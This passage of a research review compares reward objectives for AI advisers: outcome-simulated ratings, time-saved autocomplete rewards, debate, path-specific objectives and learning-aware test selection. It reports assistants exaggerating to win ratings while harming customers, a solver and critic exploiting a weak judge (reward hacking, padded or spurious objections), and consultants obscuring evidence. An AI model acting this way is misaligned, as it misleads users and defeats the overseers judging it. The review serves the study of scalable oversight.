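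They define the customer's real benefit as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that doesn't meet the customer's requirement. A suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest suitable one scores 1. When they trained the assistant on immediate ratings from a simulated customer, satisfaction rose steadily while the real benefit fell below zero.

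An immediate rating depends on what the customer expects to happen, and the assistant can raise those expectations by exaggerating. Liang and colleagues instead let the simulated customer decide, use a language model to simulate what happens next, and only then ask for a rating. The simulation may contain mistakes, but it doesn't depend on what the assistant said about the product, so the assistant can't raise its rating by adding more.

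The researchers compared two assistants trained in these ways in a study with 200 people.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants almost equally at the end of the conversation, so a developer relying on those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the one that gave much better advice.

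The method works best when the consequences are easy to simulate, such as whether a television has 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that decisions with complicated, long-term effects would need a more elaborate simulation. People also learn only about the choice they made. In the study, those who bought nothing received no further information, so they couldn't rate the assistant lower for talking them out of a good purchase. And someone who bought the right television because of a false claim would still be satisfied.

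### Rewarding a result that a computer can time

For some tools, the developer can measure the benefit directly. Predictive text exists partly to save time, so Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete*, rewarded it for time saved and not for acceptance. If a suggestion has L characters, the reward is:

- (1 − α) × L − β if the writer accepts it
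- −α × L − β if the writer ignores it
- 0 if the system suggests nothing

Here α is the time to read a character and β the time to look at a suggestion, both as fractions of the time to write a character. They initially set α at 40/521 and β at 60/521. A five-letter suggestion then scores 4.5 if the writer accepts it and −0.5 if the writer ignores it, so it is worth showing if the chance of acceptance is above 10%. Longer suggestions score higher, which removes the preference for fragments that GitHub found when it optimised for acceptance.

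Reinforcement learning with this reward brought no clear benefit. On messages from an online forum or text messages typed by a simulated user, the best learned system did no better than a simple rule that showed any suggestion to which the language model assigned a probability of at least 30%.

The researchers then timed nine people at a keyboard. Looking at a suggestion slowed them by about 9 milliseconds if it was right and 50 if it was wrong, whatever its length. When the reward used these smaller time penalties, the best policy was to show a suggestion at every opportunity, however unlikely it was to be right. Chitnis and colleagues note that real users dislike constant suggestions, but they also cite research in which people often preferred having suggestions even when these slowed them down, because typing took less effort.

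The results may also overstate how much constant suggestions help, because the researchers took their measurements at a keyboard but valued each saved character at 521 milliseconds, a figure from a system for writing by hand. Even so, the mismatch between speed and satisfaction shows that a reward based on real results can still leave out much of what people want.

### Making advisers compete

All the objectives so far need a known answer, a measured result or a simulation of one, but debate needs only a judge's verdict. Two advisers argue for opposite answers, and each earns a reward if the judge chooses its side. This still rewards changing minds, but each adviser can now gain by exposing the other's false or misleading claims.

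Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested whether having an opponent helps judges choose the right answer. Language models debated questions about long science-fiction stories that the judges couldn't read. The models could quote from the story, and software marked which quotations were real. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and possible answers. Accuracy was 78% in a third condition, called consultancy, in which a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could ask it questions.

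The researchers also made the models more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and using the one that another model rated most convincing. As persuasiveness rose, a language-model judge became more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies. More persuasive debaters improved more at arguing for right answers than for wrong ones, whereas a persuasive consultant with a wrong answer had no opponent to contradict it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the judges' mistakes in consultancies with people to the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence.

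Part of debate's advantage in this experiment may have come from the hidden story, because two advisers reveal more of it than one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) therefore used programming and logic problems that the judge could see in full. It also made the comparison fairer to the single adviser by having that adviser always defend its own answer. Adding a critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two.

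In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections instead of checking them. A developer could therefore test in advance whether a critic is likely to help, although five pairs are too few to establish this as a general rule. Letting the two sides reply to each other after their opening statements had no measurable benefit.

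People who discount advice already have an opinion, so the most relevant test is whether debate can correct a mistaken one. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror life. About half began with a mistaken general belief. Each person chose between two statements, read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

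Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but did not change significantly after a consultancy (51.3% to 48.8%). The debate group started lower, which left more room for improvement, and its final score was only moderately better than guessing. On a related point that the debate hadn't covered, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this could easily have been chance.

Debate did not reliably help AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant. This matters for training because developers usually rely on AI judges, as they need far more verdicts than people can supply.

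### What happens when a model trains on debate

The experiments above used models that had already been trained. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used debate as the training signal. A Gemini model solved hard maths problems and, in a separate role, criticised each solution. A weaker Gemini model judged each exchange eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

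Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Its reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked early and then fell. With a critic, the solver improved more slowly but largely kept its gains. Its accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by not having those answers. In practice, the stability matters more than the small gain in peak accuracy, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

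The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. The researchers stopped this by limiting objections to 150 words, but this also prevented the critic from explaining complicated errors. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably go wrong in this way unless developers restrict the debaters. They also discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

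With a still weaker judge, letting the solver answer the critic in an extra round helped prevent exploitation. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from replies, but they didn't train their models. Replies may matter more once a critic has learned which bad objections work on the judge.

None of these experiments trained debaters on human verdicts. Mathematical theories of debate offer guarantees against dishonest advisers, but they assume that an efficient algorithm does most of the checking and needs only a few human judgments. When a person does the checking, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* makes the guarantee depend on two error rates: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If each rate is at most 20%, a false claim could survive one round up to 40% of the time and three independent rounds up to about 6% of the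 time. Both error rates would be much higher for a patient who can't tell a good medical argument from a bad one.

### Removing the reward for certain kinds of influence

A developer can also calculate the reward so that the model gains nothing by influencing people in forbidden ways. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls part of the world "delicate" if it is easy to manipulate and its ideal state is hard to define. A person's political beliefs are an example. The paper's method scores each action as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have under some default action.

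In their illustration, a robot wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route. An ordinary robot learns to push the person into the river and take the short route. Under the new objective, the developer treats the person's position as delicate and calculates the reward as if the person were still on the path. Pushing then earns nothing, so the robot goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the robot will still take the short route.

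The same idea applies to the judge who starts at 60 and moves 30% of the way toward advice. The developer could treat the judge's belief about the adviser's estimate as delicate, and score every message as if the judge knew the estimate was 100. The judge would then end at 72 whatever number the adviser stated, so saying 193 would earn no more than saying 100. A good explanation would still earn more, because it could persuade the judge to move further toward 100.

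However, saying 193 would also earn no less than saying 100. The objective removes the reason to exaggerate but gives no reason to be accurate, so the developer would have to train for honesty separately. The developer also has to choose which beliefs to protect. Advice works by changing beliefs, so protecting all of them would leave the model with no reason to advise.

Removing an incentive also doesn't prevent accidental harm. Farquhar and colleagues simulated a system that recommends articles to users, who become more interested in whatever topics they see. Their method slowed the change in users' tastes without meaningfully reducing the recommendations' accuracy. But tastes still changed, and changed somewhat even when the recommendations were random. A chatbot with no incentive to shift its users' politics could still shift them through the facts it happens to mention.

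The calculation is difficult. Farquhar and colleagues show that when effects unfold over several steps, experiments alone can't measure how much of the reward came through the forbidden route. The developer needs further assumptions or a simulation of how people would have changed under the default action. That simulation is another response model, and it too may be wrong.

### Rewarding what the person learns

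An assistant that improves today's decision may leave the person no better at the next one. Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, analyse an algorithm that chooses which medical tests a doctor should use. The doctor interprets the results, possibly wrongly, but learns what each test means by using it. The algorithm minimises:

sum over time of δᵗ × squared error of the doctor's prediction at time t

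The number δ lies between 0 and 1. The closer it is to 1, the more weight the algorithm gives to future patients.

In their example, three tests should have weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the doctor's estimate of a patient's risk, but the doctor gives them weights of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. Withholding the first test adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the squared error, while showing it adds (0.8 − 0.3)² = 0.25. For a single patient, the algorithm should therefore withhold the most informative test. Now suppose the doctor learns a test's correct weight after using it once.

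| Tests the doctor uses | Error for the first patient | Error for each later patient | Total for three patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second and third | 0.0925 | 0.09 | 0.2725 |
| All three | 0.2525 | 0 | 0.2525 |

By the third patient, the gains from teaching the doctor have made up for the earlier losses. If the doctor will see patients indefinitely, using all three tests is better whenever δ is above 0.64. If the doctor learns more slowly, only halving the error in a test's weight with each use, the threshold rises to about 0.70. Noti and colleagues prove that putting more weight on the future never leads the algorithm to choose less informative tests, and neither does advising a faster learner.

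Under this objective, the algorithm can misjudge the doctor somewhat and still choose correctly. For a single patient, it should withhold the first test if the doctor gives that test a weight above 0.6. If the true weight is 0.8, an algorithm that estimates 0.65 still correctly withholds the test, but one that estimates 0.55 includes it, which adds 0.16 to the error. More generally, Noti and colleagues show that a wrong response model does harm only when it changes which tests look most valuable, and they give an upper limit on the resulting loss.

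No doctors took part. The analysis also assumes that people eventually learn the truth about any test they keep using, which is doubtful where feedback is rare or misleading. The objective counts only decisions the doctor makes while the algorithm is still choosing the tests. A doctor working alone would interpret the tests better but might not know which to order.

To reward unaided judgment itself, a developer would have to base the reward on tests like those of Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt, in which people face new problems before they see any advice.

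### How the objectives compare

The table applies four tests to each objective. A response model here includes any simulation of the listener.

| Objective | Does a false message cost the model reward? | Does it survive a wrong response model? | Can the developer measure it? | Does it protect the person's own judgment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the decision | Only if the decision gets worse | Only if the developer observes real decisions | Where results are known | No |
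| Reader's forecast | Only if the forecast gets worse | No, if it ignores discounting | Where answers are known | Partly, by informing the reader |
| Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones | Yes for the answer, no for the details | Partly; the gains carried over to five people | Where answers are known | Partly, by showing when to doubt |
| Ratings after the result | Only if the result disappoints | Partly; the gains carried over to 200 people | Where results are easy to simulate | No |
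| Time saved | Not applicable to predictive text | Yes, if the developer times real users | Easily | No |
| Winning a debate | If the opponent exposes it and the judge notices | It needs no response model, but judges have biases | Yes, from verdicts alone | Perhaps; the evidence is inconclusive |
| Reward without forbidden influence | No, but it may gain nothing either | No | Only with strong assumptions | Only the beliefs the developer protects |
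| Decisions while the person learns | The model covers choosing facts, not stating them | Yes, if the errors are small | Where results are known over time | Yes, if the person learns from experience |

None of these objectives penalises every false statement, so each would need a separate check on honesty, such as the penalties Wei and colleagues gave their prosecutors. The choice among them depends mostly on what the developer can find out. A forecasting tool can use real decisions, because next month's sales will show which orders were good. An assistant that advises on careers or contested policies will rarely get such a signal. Debate is the only objective in the table that needs neither a known answer nor a simulated one, but debate experiments have not yet shown that training on ordinary users' verdicts would make advisers more truthful.
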